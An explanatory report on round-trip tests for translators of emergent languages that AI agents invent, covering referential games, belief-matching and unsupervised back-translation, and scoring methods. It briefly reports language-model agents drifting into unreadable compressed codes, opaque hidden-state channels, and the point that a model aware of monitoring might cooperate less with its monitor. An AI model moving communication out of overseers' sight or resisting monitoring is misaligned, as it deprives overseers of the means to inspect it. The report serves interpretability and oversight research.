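# Round-trip tests for translators of languages invented by AI agents

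## Agent-invented messages and the idea of a round-trip test

AI agents that learn to cooperate on a task can develop their own message system, which researchers call emergent communication or emergent language. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, describes it as communication that arises from the agents' interaction, without anyone programming it in. The system a particular group develops is its protocol. People usually can't read it, so some researchers build translators that turn the messages into English.

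A round-trip test checks such a translator. The tester translates a message into natural language, translates that text back into the protocol, and compares the result with the original. If the two versions differ, the tester can still check whether the receiving agent responds to both in the same way. Commercial translators use much the same check on human languages, but for agent protocols it is still mostly a proposal.

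### Winning the game without being understood

Much of the research uses a referential game, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. A speaker sees a target and sends a message, and a listener uses the message to pick the target out from several candidates. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, played it with photographs. Say the speaker sees a giraffe. It sends a string of six symbols from an alphabet of 64, none of which means anything at the start of training. The listener receives the string along with two photos, the giraffe and a red fire hydrant, and has to choose. Training adjusts both agents towards right choices, over and over, until the strings start to work. (There is also a version without candidates. In the generative game that *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines, the listener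 has to reconstruct the target, and the score depends on how far off the reconstruction is.)

The trained agents' strings carry information about the picture. With one wrong photo in the line-up, trained pairs chose correctly 94 to 97% of the time, depending on how similar the photos were. With nine wrong photos, they chose correctly 71 to 80% of the time. Untrained agents sending arbitrary strings scored close to chance, at 54% with one wrong photo and 14% with nine.

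The score doesn't show what information a message carries. When the other picture is a fire hydrant, a message wins equally well whether it means "animal", "tall thing", "yellowish brown" or "dry grass at the bottom". *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) makes the same point about a different coordination task, where the reward determines whether the agents succeed, but not which symbol stands for which state. No two training runs in that experiment produced the same assignment of symbols. When Levy and colleagues translated protocols from separate runs of the same game, how well a given test picture was translated in one run had almost no correlation with how well it was translated in another, which they take as a sign that each run develops a distinct protocol. A dictionary for one pair of agents is therefore probably not much use for another.

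The gap can be even wider when the candidates look alike. In the hardest version of the game, every photo shows the same kind of object, such as a giraffe, and the agents used only 56% of the symbols available to them. Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents relied instead on camera angle, background and the size of the object. If this guess is right, the messages are about things that a person describing the photo would seldom mention.

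### Symbols and vectors

The giraffe messages use a discrete protocol, in which each message is a sequence of symbols from a fixed list. Six positions and 64 symbols allow about 69 billion different messages, but the agents use a tiny fraction of them and mostly repeat strings from training. Message length and vocabulary size vary between experiments. In *EmCom-Diffusion* (2026), the speaker sends eight tokens from a vocabulary of 256, and the listener has to find the target among 128 images.

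In a continuous protocol, the message is a vector, a list of numbers that can take any value in a range. A discrete message can survive a round trip unchanged, and if it doesn't, the tester can count the symbols that changed. A vector almost never returns exactly, so the tester has to decide how close is close enough, and even nearby vectors may affect the listener differently.

Referential games are a laboratory set-up with small networks, and most people will never run into one. Unreadable messages now also turn up between language models, which start out fluent in English. Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *GLOSSOGEN*, had pairs of language-model agents treat a fictional, cube-shaped alien. One agent could see the symptoms, the other had the treatment instructions, and every character they sent cost them time. Given a budget of 150 characters and a chance to confer between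 rounds, agents running on GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 often drifted away from English. One GPT 5.4 message read "@L12gA". It stood for an instruction to sound a gentle tone near all six faces of the alien for 12 seconds, starting from the left, then let the tone fade and wait for the creature's hum to settle. Nothing in the task rewarded the agents for hiding what they meant; a shortage of characters was enough. (Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue that most people would struggle to decode such messages, but they did not try them on human readers.)

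In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) did use human readers, on a small scale. They prompted models to compress ten long passages into dense strings of abbreviations, symbols and scraps of several languages, then asked university students and Gemini 3.1 Pro three questions about each passage. The students' accuracy dropped on the compressed versions, while the model's stayed high. In a separate trial, pairs of agents that exchanged messages in this style used 39 to 44% fewer tokens and kept at least 96.6% of their score. These codes are less closely related to the protocols above because they come from a prompt, not from agents learning a task together. They may also be easier to translate, since models from other companies could usually answer questions from them, with losses that depended on which model had compressed the text.

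The more radical departure is to skip text altogether. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, reviews eighteen methods by which one language model passes its internal state straight into another. Depending on the method, the message may be:

- embeddings, the vectors into which a model converts its input words;
- hidden states, the activations that come out of one of the model's layers;
- the key-value cache, the stored record that lets a model look back over text it has already processed.

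Sending hidden states instead of text is attractive because it is faster and has more capacity. Liu puts a single word-piece at 15 to 17 bits at most and a single hidden state at over 40,000, although the larger number measures raw storage and is a poor guide to how much of it holds anything useful. However, people can't inspect the channel without extra tools. The messages can also affect the receiving model's answers. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) describes one such set-up, in which changing a single private fact known to the sending model shifted the receiving model's probability of giving the target answer by 13.8 percentage points.

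### Out and back

The forward translator, F, maps agent messages to natural language, and the back-translator, G, maps natural language to agent messages. F translates a message m into the text F(m), and G translates that text back into a message, G(F(m)). In the giraffe game, m might be a string of six symbols, F(m) the sentence "a giraffe standing by a tree", and G(F(m)) another string of six symbols.

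Suppose five of the six match. The tester can record that as a measure of message recovery. Or the tester can measure listener agreement by giving the listener the returned string with the same two photos and checking whether it makes the same choice as it did with the original message. If the listener picked the hydrant the first time, it should pick the hydrant again. The two measures can differ because a message may hold information that the listener never uses. For this reason, *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) treats what a sender encodes and what a receiver uses as separate quantities, and measures the latter by how much changing the message changes the receiver's behaviour.

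Listener agreement is informative only if the tester replaces the message and keeps everything else the same. This is easy in a referential game. It is also possible in at least some systems that exchange internal states. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) describes one in which the experimenters can replace the sender's message without changing the receiver's own context or its work in progress.

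A round-trip test can be run without a bilingual speaker or a reference text. Someone checking a translation from Finnish can ask a person who speaks both languages, or compare it with an existing professional translation. A protocol that two small networks invented last week has no bilingual speakers, and usually no texts that exist in both languages. Levy and colleagues therefore used captions that people had written for the same photographs, scoring each translation against whichever of five captions it matched best. But a caption records what a person noticed in the photo, and the message may have been about something else. A round trip uses the original message and the listener, both of which the tester still has, so the tester can repeat it on as many messages as the agents have sent.

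Language-model agents are a partial exception, since they know English and can answer questions about their code. Newcomers to the alien-treatment task, without being prompted, sent their partners queries like "P7?" to find out what a term meant. This worked because everyone was cooperating. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out that a model that notices it is being monitored might be less cooperative with the monitor.

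A reverse trip starts and ends in natural language. An English sentence t becomes the message G(t), which then becomes the English sentence F(G(t)). This is a different test because the tester chooses the sentences, so it covers only the messages those sentences produce. If the agents' real messages are about camera angles and no one writes a test sentence about camera angles, the reverse trip will miss those messages. A trip that starts from recorded messages at least begins with what the agents actually sent.

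### Three things called back-translation

The literature uses "back-translation" for several different things, sometimes within one paper.

In machine translation, back-translation is most often a training method. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard approach. To train a translator from English into another language, researchers take real sentences in that language, use an existing model to translate them into rough English, and train the new translator to recover the real sentences from the rough English. The aim is to create training pairs, not to check translations. This report calls the method "back-translation training".

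The translation industry uses round trips that begin in a human language as a quality check. *From Binary to Bilingual* (2025) describes how the US National Weather Service uses a separate model to put a translated forecast back into English, then compares the result with the original. The returned English is often clumsy, which the Weather Service accepts because it wants a literal rendering that exposes errors in meaning.

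"Back-translation" sometimes means only the return translation. *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace* (2023) describes translation from language A to language B, "then back-translation from B to A". The back-translator G does this second step.

Levy and colleagues use the word for both a step in training their translator and a test they would like someone to run on it, which can easily confuse readers.

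### What has been tried

The test appears near the end of their paper, among suggestions for future work. They briefly propose assessing faithfulness by translating a message from the protocol into English and back, then having the listener (their "Receiver") evaluate how well the result captures the details of the original. They don't specify whether the listener should play the game again or do something else, how to score it, or what would count as a pass. Their training method already involves translating in both directions, so they probably had what they needed for a first attempt.

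Eight searches of arXiv and one of the wider web found no later published trial of this check, though the searches were not exhaustive and one may exist. The absence of a trial would fit the state of the field, since *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) observes that the interpretation of agents' messages in general has not been studied extensively.

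A handful of experiments have tested part of a round trip. The earliest, *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017), treated a message and an English phrase as equivalent if they lead a listener to the same belief about the world. The researchers put their translator between an agent with an invented protocol and a model trained to communicate as people do, and scored how well the two played together, both with the agent speaking and with the agent listening. Translation by matching beliefs beat the alternatives in both directions, though scores were much lower in a driving game than in simple reference games. They tested each direction separately and did not translate any message and then translate it back.

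Other work tests only the return leg. *Speaking Your Language* (2024) derived a dictionary of a protocol from statistical associations, composed messages from it, and gave them to the listener. With one simple type of message, the listener chose correctly over 90% of the time on average, compared with 20% by chance. Accuracy was lower for messages built from several parts. It was near chance in one condition and higher in another, where some pairs of agents passed 75%. This is decent evidence that people can write in an invented protocol, at least in its simpler parts. In *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (2021), listeners could use human-written captions converted into the agents' message format. But their training had included 100 examples chosen to align the agents' messages with human language, a head start that most listeners would lack.

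The closest thing to a direct trial is a reverse trip, from English into the code and back, in the alien-treatment experiments. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues froze both agents at the end of a run. They asked one agent how to say an English meaning in the code, then showed the result to the other and asked what it meant. A language model that did not see the code compared the original English with the final English and scored the match 0, 0.5 or 1. A person who scored 150 of the same answers blind agreed with the model 83% of the time, and the model was more often the stricter of the two. Many of the meanings required combinations that the agents had never used, and agents on all three models conveyed some of them.

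"Some" is a low bar, and the set-up differs from the one Levy and colleagues had in mind. The agents did their own translating, which matters more than the difference in the direction of the round trip. Success shows that the two agents share a code with working rules, but not whether an outsider's translator has read that code correctly.

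## How translators to and from natural language are built

Machine translators usually learn from parallel text, which consists of sentences paired with their translations. A language invented by AI agents has none, so the builder has to connect it to English another way. One method compares the situations in which agents and people say things, another uses photographs that both have described, and a third relies on patterns within each language. The choice affects the round-trip test because the third method already includes a round trip in its training.

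### Matching beliefs

*Translating Neuralese* starts from records of agents talking to agents and people talking to people about the same kinds of things. Each record includes the speaker's situation. The researchers use them to estimate how likely an agent is to send a given message, and how likely a person is to use a given phrase, in each situation.

Bayes' rule turns these estimates into beliefs. Write s for the speaker's situation, c for what the listener can see, and m for the message. A listener who knows how the speaker talks should give each possible situation the probability

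p(s | m, c) = p(m | s) p(s, c) / Σ p(m | s′) p(s′, c)

where the sum covers every situation s′ the speaker might be in. The same rule works for an English phrase t in place of m.

Suppose the listener sees two colour patches, sky blue and navy, which are equally likely to be the target. The agent sends a certain message for 80% of sky-blue targets and 20% of navy ones, so a listener who receives it should be 80% confident that the target is sky blue. People say "blue" 70% of the time for either patch, and "light" 30% of the time for sky blue and 10% for navy. A listener should therefore be 50% confident in sky blue after hearing "blue" and 75% confident after hearing "light". "Light" is the better translation because 75% is closer to 80%, even though people say "blue" far more often.

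To measure how far apart two beliefs are, the method uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical beliefs and grows as they separate. In the colour example it is about 0.007 for "light" and 0.19 for "blue". A message can come up in many contexts, so the full criterion is an average:

q(m, t) = E[ Σ p(s | m, c) log ( p(s | m, c) / p(s | t, c) ) ]

The inner sum runs over the speaker's possible situations. The average E gives most weight to situations in which both m and t are likely. The forward translator F picks the phrase with the lowest q(m, t), and the back-translator G picks the message with the lowest q(t, m). Nobody can add up every possible situation in a realistic game, so the researchers estimate the score from a random sample. (They considered matching the listener's actions instead, but a phrase can prompt the right action and still leave a false belief.)

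The result is a two-way dictionary of whole phrases, which can't compose new sentences. For photographs of birds it has only 50 two-word phrases, while each agent message is a vector of 64 numbers. Many messages therefore have to share a phrase, and G can return only one message for each phrase. A round trip would usually fail to recover the exact message, though the listener might well respond to the returned message as it would to the original.

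The researchers tested the dictionary on colours, birds and a driving game. In the main test, a listener receives a translated message and two candidate situations, and guesses which one the speaker was in. For translations into English, the listener is a simple simulated human, whose guesses matched real people's 83% of the time for colours and 77% for birds and driving. For translations into the protocol, the listener is the agent.

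For colours and birds, belief matching did better than both random choice and a "direct" dictionary, which picks the phrase people use most often in the situations where the agent sends the message. With colours, the simulated human guessed slightly better from translated agent messages than from human descriptions. The researchers think the agents had found a better way to describe colours, and that the translation preserved it.

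In the driving game, two cars have to reach their goals without colliding, and neither driver can see the other. Guessing at random between two situations is right 50% of the time. The simulated human was right 57% of the time with translated agent messages, compared with 77% with messages from people. In the other direction, agents were right 61% of the time with translated human messages, compared with 85% with messages from other agents. The direct dictionary scored 45% in both directions.

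The team also replayed recordings of human drivers, translated their messages into the protocol, and let an agent drive the other car. The agent's average reward was 1.54, compared with 1.35 for random translations and 1.93 for two agents sharing a protocol. But the share of games completed was only slightly higher than with random translations, at 67% compared with 64%, and the direct dictionary also reached 67%.

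Each trial translates only once, so the scores for F and G don't determine how well the two would work in sequence. The second translation could add errors or undo those made by the first.

### Pairing through photographs

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, made their own parallel text. They showed a trained speaker photos that already had English captions, and paired each of its messages with the caption for the same photo. Using pairs from 50,000 photos, they trained an ordinary translation model to produce the caption from the message. They did not build a back-translator because they wanted a score for protocols and didn't need one, but swapping the two sides of each pair would give the training data for it.

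The translation score measures how easily a protocol translates, which is treated as a sign of how closely it resembles human language. It was tested on 200 snapshots of protocols at different stages of training, to see whether it predicted how much a language model gained from practising on a protocol before learning Romanian or Hebrew. The score's correlation with that gain was 0.76 for Romanian and 0.83 for Hebrew. The correlations for the agents' accuracy in the game were slightly lower, at 0.67 and 0.74. Topographic similarity, a popular measure of whether similar pictures get similar messages, had almost no correlation with the gain. These results are reasonable evidence that the translation score reflects something about a protocol as a whole, but they provide little evidence about whether any particular translation is right.

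The weak point is pairing messages with captions, because the person who wrote the caption was describing a photo, while the speaker was trying to distinguish it from 255 others. If a message is about dry grass, and most of the photos with dry grass also contain a giraffe, the translator will learn to write "giraffe". It produces what people tend to write about photos that receive this message, which may differ from what the message conveys.

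*Translating Neuralese* raised the objection five years earlier that an agent and a person in the same situation may say things that serve different purposes. Levy and colleagues still describe both methods as translation from parallel data, and warn that such data can introduce bias. This seems a little unfair to the belief-matching method, which compares beliefs to avoid assuming that two utterances from one situation mean the same thing.

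Photos can also connect two languages when no photo has a description in both. *Emergent Translation in Multi-Agent Communication* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2017) did this with human languages, including English and Japanese, using captions from a separate set of photos for each language. Each agent learned to describe photos in its own language and to pick out photos from the other's descriptions. To translate an English sentence, the Japanese-speaking agent converts it into the internal form it uses for photos, then describes the result as though it were a photo. A listener in a referential game already connects messages with photos, so a similar method could probably work for a protocol.

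### Translating without any pairs

Levy and colleagues give their translator a set of messages and a set of English captions, without indicating which go together. The captions describe the same collection of photos that the agents see (about 592,000 captions for 118,000 training photos), so the two sets cover the same subjects, which probably helps a great deal. Chronopoulou, Stojanovski and Fraser (2020) note in *Reusing a Pretrained Language Model on Languages with Limited Corpora* that unsupervised translation works when the collections of text are large, good and comparable, and scores near zero otherwise.

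Levy's team used the system from that paper, which has three stages. First, a language model learns English by filling in hidden words. Second, the researchers add the protocol's symbols to the model's vocabulary and train it further on messages and English together. Including English at this stage can be essential. When Chronopoulou and colleagues adapted an English model using only Macedonian, it forgot much of its English, and its later translations into English scored 2.7 on BLEU, against 22.0 when they used both languages. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

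The third stage turns the model into a translator by alternating two exercises, denoising and back-translation training.

In denoising, the model receives a damaged sentence and has to restore it. Levy's team shuffled, dropped and blanked out symbols and words. The damage is necessary because, as Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017) explain in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, a model that gets the intact sentence soon learns to copy it word by word. It would copy a string of random words just as well, so it has learned nothing about the language. With C for the damage, m for a message and t for an English caption, the loss that training reduces is

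Denoising loss = E[ −log P(m | C(m)) ] + E[ −log P(t | C(t)) ]

The first term averages over recorded messages and the second over captions. Each is small when the model gives the undamaged original a high probability.

Denoising teaches the model what messages look like and what captions look like, but not how the two are related. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2017) makes this point about human languages, and adds back-translation training to deal with it. Lample, Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation*, write out that loss as well. In terms of F and G, it is

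Back-translation loss = E[ −log P_G(m | F(m)) ] + E[ −log P_F(t | G(t)) ]

Here P_G is the probability that G assigns to a message, and P_F is the probability that F assigns to a caption. The current F translates a real message m into English, possibly very badly, and training adjusts G to make m a more likely output from that English. Then G translates a real caption into a message, and training adjusts F in the same way. As each translator improves, it produces better training data for the other.

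It is a bit surprising that this works. Lample and colleagues call the task "ill-posed" because there are many ways to match up the sentences of two languages, and the starting point has to favour the right one. When they started an English-to-French system from random word vectors, its score fell from about 25 to 10.5. English and French share many word fragments, but a protocol symbol such as "s53" has nothing in common with any English word. The starting point for a protocol must therefore come from the pre-trained model and from statistical patterns, such as which things are common and which tend to appear together.

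Photos could provide a firmer connection. In *Learning to translate by learning to communicate*, Downey, Liu and colleagues (2022) had a translation model play a referential game before back-translation training. When the speaker in the game worked from captions, Nepali-to-English translation rose from 4.7 to 6.2 BLEU, but when it worked from the images, the score fell to 0.08. A game can therefore help, but the result depends heavily on what the speaker works from, and nobody seems to have tried combining a game with back-translation on an agent protocol.

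There are newer systems than the 2020 one. In *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation*, Aharon, Shaki and Kraus (2026) train several translators for the same two languages, each with a different third language, and use their averaged output as new training pairs. This raised chrF, a score based on matching runs of characters, by an average of only 1.7 points from English and 0.67 into English. For agents in more complex environments, *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* proposes training a dedicated language model on their messages and then mixing in human text. Levy's team did something close to this on a small scale.

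### Four games and their translations

Levy and colleagues trained agents on four versions of the referential game, which differ in how they choose the nine wrong photos. In the Random game, the photos can show anything. In the Inter-category game, the target and the wrong photos all come from different categories. In the Supercategory game, they all come from one broad group, such as animals, and in the Category game, they all show the same kind of object. The scores below are averages over three protocols for each game.

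| Game | Messages to English, BLEU | Match between English and photo, CLIP | English to messages, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-category | 9.21 | 0.191 | 26.8 |
| Category | 7.41 | 0.180 | 39.3 |
| Random | 6.85 | 0.183 | 27.8 |
| Supercategory | 6.08 | 0.176 | 14.6 |
| Untrained agents | 0.071 | 0.151 | not reported |

Messages from the Supercategory game, the second hardest, translated worst. The researchers had expected harder games to produce more detailed messages that would be easier to translate. The Supercategory agents used the most varied messages, which may have made the patterns harder to learn. The researchers suspect the Inter-category game did best because it encourages agents to signal what kind of thing is in the photo, as captions do.

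A BLEU score of 9 is low by the standards of human translation. For comparison, Levy's team ran the same system on 30,000 Chinese captions and got 5.65. It translated a caption about two zebras strolling across grassland as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field," which is fluent and plausible but names the wrong animal.

The system makes similar mistakes with agent messages. It translated the message for a photo of a table with a laptop and a monitor as "A table with a laptop and a mouse", though the photo showed no mouse. The researchers think the system had learned to produce captions of a certain length and filled the remaining space. Other translations put a child on a bed where the caption has a dog, or add a dog to a group of people on a beach. These examples come from the 1,000 best-scoring translations, so typical ones are presumably worse.

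The messages may also be vaguer than the English sentences they are translated into. In a separate analysis of photos that each show one kind of thing, only 45% of messages were used for a single broad group of objects more than 70% of the time. If the agents send the same message for photos of several different things, no detailed English sentence can be right for all of those photos.

The scores for translating English into messages look much better, but they are hard to interpret. In the Category game, the message for two men playing a video game was s44 followed by five s53s, and the message for a herd of sheep was s55 followed by the same five symbols. A translator that confused the two would still get five symbols out of six right. Repetitive protocols probably get high BLEU scores partly for this reason, and the Category game has the most repetitive protocol of the four. The results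 also varied a lot between protocols from the same game, with standard errors from 6 to 16 points.

### What the scores measure

BLEU gives a translation into English a higher score the more wording it shares with a caption, so a single wrong word lowers the score only slightly, even if it changes the meaning. For example, one photo in the Random game has the caption "A woman on a court with a tennis racket", and the translation differs only in having "man" in place of "woman".

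Levy's team report several other comparisons with the captions. METEOR counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches. ROUGE-L, which Yao and colleagues also use, measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. BERTScore compares vectors that a language model computes for the words, so it can match paraphrases. All of these metrics can show that a translation resembles a person's caption for the photo, but the message isn't always about what the caption describes.

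The CLIP score uses a model trained on images and text to compare the translation with the photo itself instead of with a caption. Real captions score 0.29, translated messages 0.18 to 0.19, and translations from untrained agents 0.15. The differences between the four games are smaller than the reported standard errors, so they shouldn't count for much. A translation can also match the photo in ways the message didn't convey. If a translator adds a sink to its description of a kitchen, the photo will often contain one, which raises the score.

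The comparison with untrained agents is less demanding than it looks. A translator that ignored its input and always wrote "a man standing in a field" would probably score more than 0.071, because such phrases are so common in captions. The gap does show that the trained agents' messages contained information the system could use, but not how much of each sentence came from the message and how much from general knowledge of captions. Scoring each translation against the captions of a different photo would help separate the two.

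None of these scores directly measures whether someone reading the English would learn what the message conveys, so Levy and colleagues suggest a round trip as a further check.

### A round trip inside the training

The first term of the back-translation loss, −log P_G(m | F(m)), already scores a round trip. F translates a message m into English, and training rewards G for recovering m. The second term does the same for the reverse trip, from English to a message and back. So if a tester measures message recovery using F and G from this training, the result mostly shows how well training reduced the loss, and it isn't independent evidence that the English is right.

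Testing on new messages would help less than usual, because in the four games only 0.8 to 6.9% of the messages agents sent for test photos were absent from the training messages.

Suppose F always turns the zebra message into a sentence about elephants. G learns English from F's sentences, so it learns to turn that sentence back into the zebra message. Neither loss compares the sentence with the photo. The other terms push F towards sentences that look like real captions, and a sentence about elephants can look like one.

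Some systems limit how closely the two directions can adapt to each other. When Lample and colleagues train the second translator on the first one's output, they don't pass the correction back to the first, so F gets no direct reward for making its English easy for G to decode. But both directions share an encoder and decoder, so training one direction still affects the other. Levy's team also train a single model to translate both ways.

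Researchers sometimes also use round-trip scores to choose between versions of a translator. In 2017, Lample and colleagues picked the version with the highest round-trip BLEU because they had no parallel text. *An Effective Approach to Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2019) tunes the translator's settings using the round-trip score and a penalty for disfluent text. A tester therefore needs to know how the builders selected the final model, as well as how they trained it. A failed round-trip test is still informative, since it means the pair of translators can't recover messages even after training to do so.

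The other two methods don't reward recovery, so a successful round trip would be somewhat stronger evidence. *Translating Neuralese* derives F and G by comparing beliefs, but both depend on the same estimates of how people and agents talk, so an error in those estimates could affect both. A back-translator trained on the photo pairs of Yao and colleagues would never see F's output during training, but it would learn from the same captions as F. If F learns from those captions to translate the dry-grass message as "giraffe", G will probably learn to translate "giraffe" as the dry-grass message.

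## Running the test: does the message or the listener's response survive?

Levy and colleagues left the details of the round trip open, so a tester has to decide which messages to use, what each translator may see, and how to judge whether the listener's response survived. Most of the practical guidance comes from related work, namely studies of whether agents use each other's messages at all and audits of language models that exchange internal states.

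### The procedure

The tester needs the forward translator F, the back-translator G and the trained listener. One workable version of the test has seven steps.

1. Record games that neither translator met in training. For each game, save the message m, the candidates in order, the target, the listener's random seed and its choice.
2. Replay m to the listener, which should make the same choice as before. If it doesn't, something other than the message is affecting it, and the tester has to fix that first.
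3. Translate m into English with F, which should see the message but not the photo.
4. Translate the English back with G, which should see nothing but the English. Call the returned message m′.
5. Compare m′ with m.
6. Give the listener m′ with the same candidates, order and seed, and compare its choice with the original one.
7. Repeat step 6 with messages that ought to fail, such as a random message or one from another game.

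Unseen messages are hard to find because Levy's agents mostly reused strings from training. The tester would have to pick some strings in advance and keep every copy of them out of the translators' training data.

Keeping G away from the original message is easier. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for translation between human languages, requests the return translation separately, with no context from the first request.

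The order of the candidates can strongly affect which one the listener picks. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) tested language models on multiple-choice questions. An unchanged rerun reproduced every answer, but moving the options along by one place changed between 7% and 75% of answers, depending on the set-up. A tester who shuffled the candidates between the two plays could easily blame the translators for changes caused by the shuffling.

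The random seed matters if the listener chooses at random in proportion to its confidence. Suppose it picks the giraffe 80% of the time and the hydrant 20%. Two runs with different seeds on the same message would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

If the tester can read the probability the listener assigns to each candidate, comparing these probabilities will reveal changes too small to alter its choice. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* does this for language models, though in its experiments large shifts in probability did not reliably coincide with changes in accuracy.

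### The scores

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Exact match | Share of messages for which m′ = m |
| Edit distance | Fewest symbols to insert, delete or replace to turn m′ into m |
| Vector distance | √Σ(mₖ − m′ₖ)², summed over the numbers in the message |
| Listener agreement | Share of games in which the listener makes the same choice on m′ as on m |
| Task accuracy | Share of games in which the listener picks the target on m′ |
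| Accuracy retained above chance | (accuracy on m′ − chance) / (accuracy on m − chance) |

Exact match, edit distance and vector distance all measure message recovery. *Lost in Machine Translation* (2019), which translated between English and German, makes the case for measuring it, because nobody can recover the original sentence if the translation has merged meanings that the original kept apart.

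Edit distance gives credit for a near miss, but it counts every symbol equally even though some matter more than others. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025) trained agents to describe photographs in ten-symbol messages. In protocols that developed over a perfectly reliable channel, hiding the first symbol could reduce accuracy by around 10% more than hiding any other. The researchers think the listener uses the first symbol to narrow down the candidates.

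When messages are vectors, the training method sometimes indicates how close a returned message needs to be to the original. In *Translating Neuralese*, the agents sent 64 numbers at a time, and training added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each number. The noise typically moved a message by about 2.4 (0.3 × √64), so the listener learned to handle displacements of that size. A returned vector within 2.4 of the original is therefore probably close enough, although a translation error may push it in one particular direction that affects the listener's response, while the noise pushes equally in all directions.

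Accuracy retained above chance corrects for lucky guesses. Suppose a listener choosing among ten photos is right 75% of the time with original messages and 42.5% of the time with returned ones. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the listener retains half of its accuracy above chance (32.5 of 65 points).

Listener agreement and task accuracy differ because listeners make mistakes, and a good round trip reproduces those mistakes too. Accuracy can also stay the same while many choices change. Suppose the listener gets 75 of 100 games right with the original messages. With the returned messages, it gets 15 of those 75 wrong and 15 of the other 25 right. Accuracy is still 75%, but the listener's choice has changed in at least 30 games, so agreement is at most 70%.

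Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, found a real case of this among language models answering medical exam questions. Each model first answered alone, then received another model's solution, either as full text or as hidden states, and could revise its answer. Estimated overall accuracy was almost identical, at 70.9% for text and 71.1% for hidden states, even though the two channels affected the receivers' answers differently. When the sender was right, receivers corrected 80% of their wrong answers after text and 54% after hidden states. When the sender was wrong, receivers kept only 42% of their right answers after text, compared with 72% after hidden states.

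### Four cards

A small example shows how far the scores can diverge. Four cards are equally likely to be the target, and the speaker has a one-symbol message for each. It sends a for the red circle, b for the red square, c for the blue circle and d for the blue square. It also has a synonym for d, e, and uses the two equally often. The listener sees all four cards and always picks the right one.

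A faithful translator turns both d and e into "blue square". The back-translator has to return one message for that phrase and always returns d. Messages a, b and c, which account for 75% of games, come back intact, and so does d, which accounts for another 12.5%. Only e changes, so message recovery is 87.5% by exact match. The listener picks the blue square on d just as it did on e, so its choices before and after the round trip agree in 100% of games.

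A translator that keeps only the colour writes "red" for a and b, and "blue" for c, d and e. The back-translator returns a for "red" and c for "blue". Messages for circles come back unchanged, but messages for squares come back as messages for circles, so message recovery, listener agreement and task accuracy are all 50%. A random guess is right 25% of the time, so the translator has kept a third of the accuracy above chance (25 points out of 75).

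In the final version of the test, the listener has to put the card on a red pile or a blue pile instead of picking a card. The colour-only translator now gets 100% agreement, although it loses as much information as before.

| Translator and task | Message recovery | Listener agreement | Accuracy retained above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, pick a card | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Colour only, pick a card | 50% | 50% | 33% |
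| Colour only, sort by colour | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Message recovery is too harsh on the faithful translator. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, have a similar complaint about context independence, an existing measure of how closely messages match concepts, which marks a protocol down for having synonyms. One remedy is to swap d and e in many recorded games. If the listener never changes its choice, the tester can reasonably count them as the same message. (They might still differ in some way that these games don't bring out.)

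When the task is easy, listener agreement gives the colour-only translator too high a score. The tester can make the task harder by replaying the returned messages with candidates that differ in only one respect, such as a red circle and a red square. With photographs, the tester can try the returned giraffe message against other giraffes as well as against a fire hydrant. The original message has to succeed on the harder set too, or there is nothing for the translation to preserve.

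### The right action and the wrong belief

A listener can also take the right action while believing something false. *Translating Neuralese* gives an example with two languages for shapes. One has a different word for each shape, and the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the target's size. There are three possible targets. One has few sides and is large. The other two have many sides, and of these the hexagon is large and the other is small.

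If only the listener's action matters, a translator should translate "hexagon" into the two-word language as "few". That word is false of a hexagon, but it guarantees that the listener pulls the correct lever, "large". "Many" is true and narrows the target down to two shapes, but one of them is small, so the listener may pull the wrong lever.

In a round trip, "few" would probably come back as the word for the few-sided shape. The listener would pull "large", as it did for "hexagon", and the tester would record perfect agreement on that message. Comparing the recovered message with the original would reveal the change, unless G learned to turn "few" back into "hexagon", which is how a pair of translators can pass with false text.

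The tester can also catch the error by asking the listener to guess the speaker's situation. If the listener has to name the shape, for example, knowing only its size isn't enough.

### How much reward a mistranslation can cost

Matching beliefs might seem to put performance at risk, since "many" is the truer translation and the worse instruction. *Translating Neuralese* proves that the damage has a limit. Let D be an upper bound on q, the average KL divergence between the beliefs that a message and its translation produce. Then

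expected reward with translation ≥ expected reward without translation − √(2D)

The result holds for a game in which the speaker sends one message and the listener takes one action. The reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that action and on what the speaker and listener observe. The listener must be rational, meaning it works out how likely each of the speaker's situations is and picks the action with the highest expected reward. D must use natural logarithms.

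The proof first uses KL divergence to bound total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs give to any event. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence is at least twice the square of this distance, so the average distance is at most √(D/2). With rewards between 0 and 1, evaluating an action under one belief instead of the other changes its expected reward by no more than the distance. The proof makes that switch twice, once for the action the listener would have chosen and once for the action it does choose, which gives a total bound of 2√(D/2) = √(2D).

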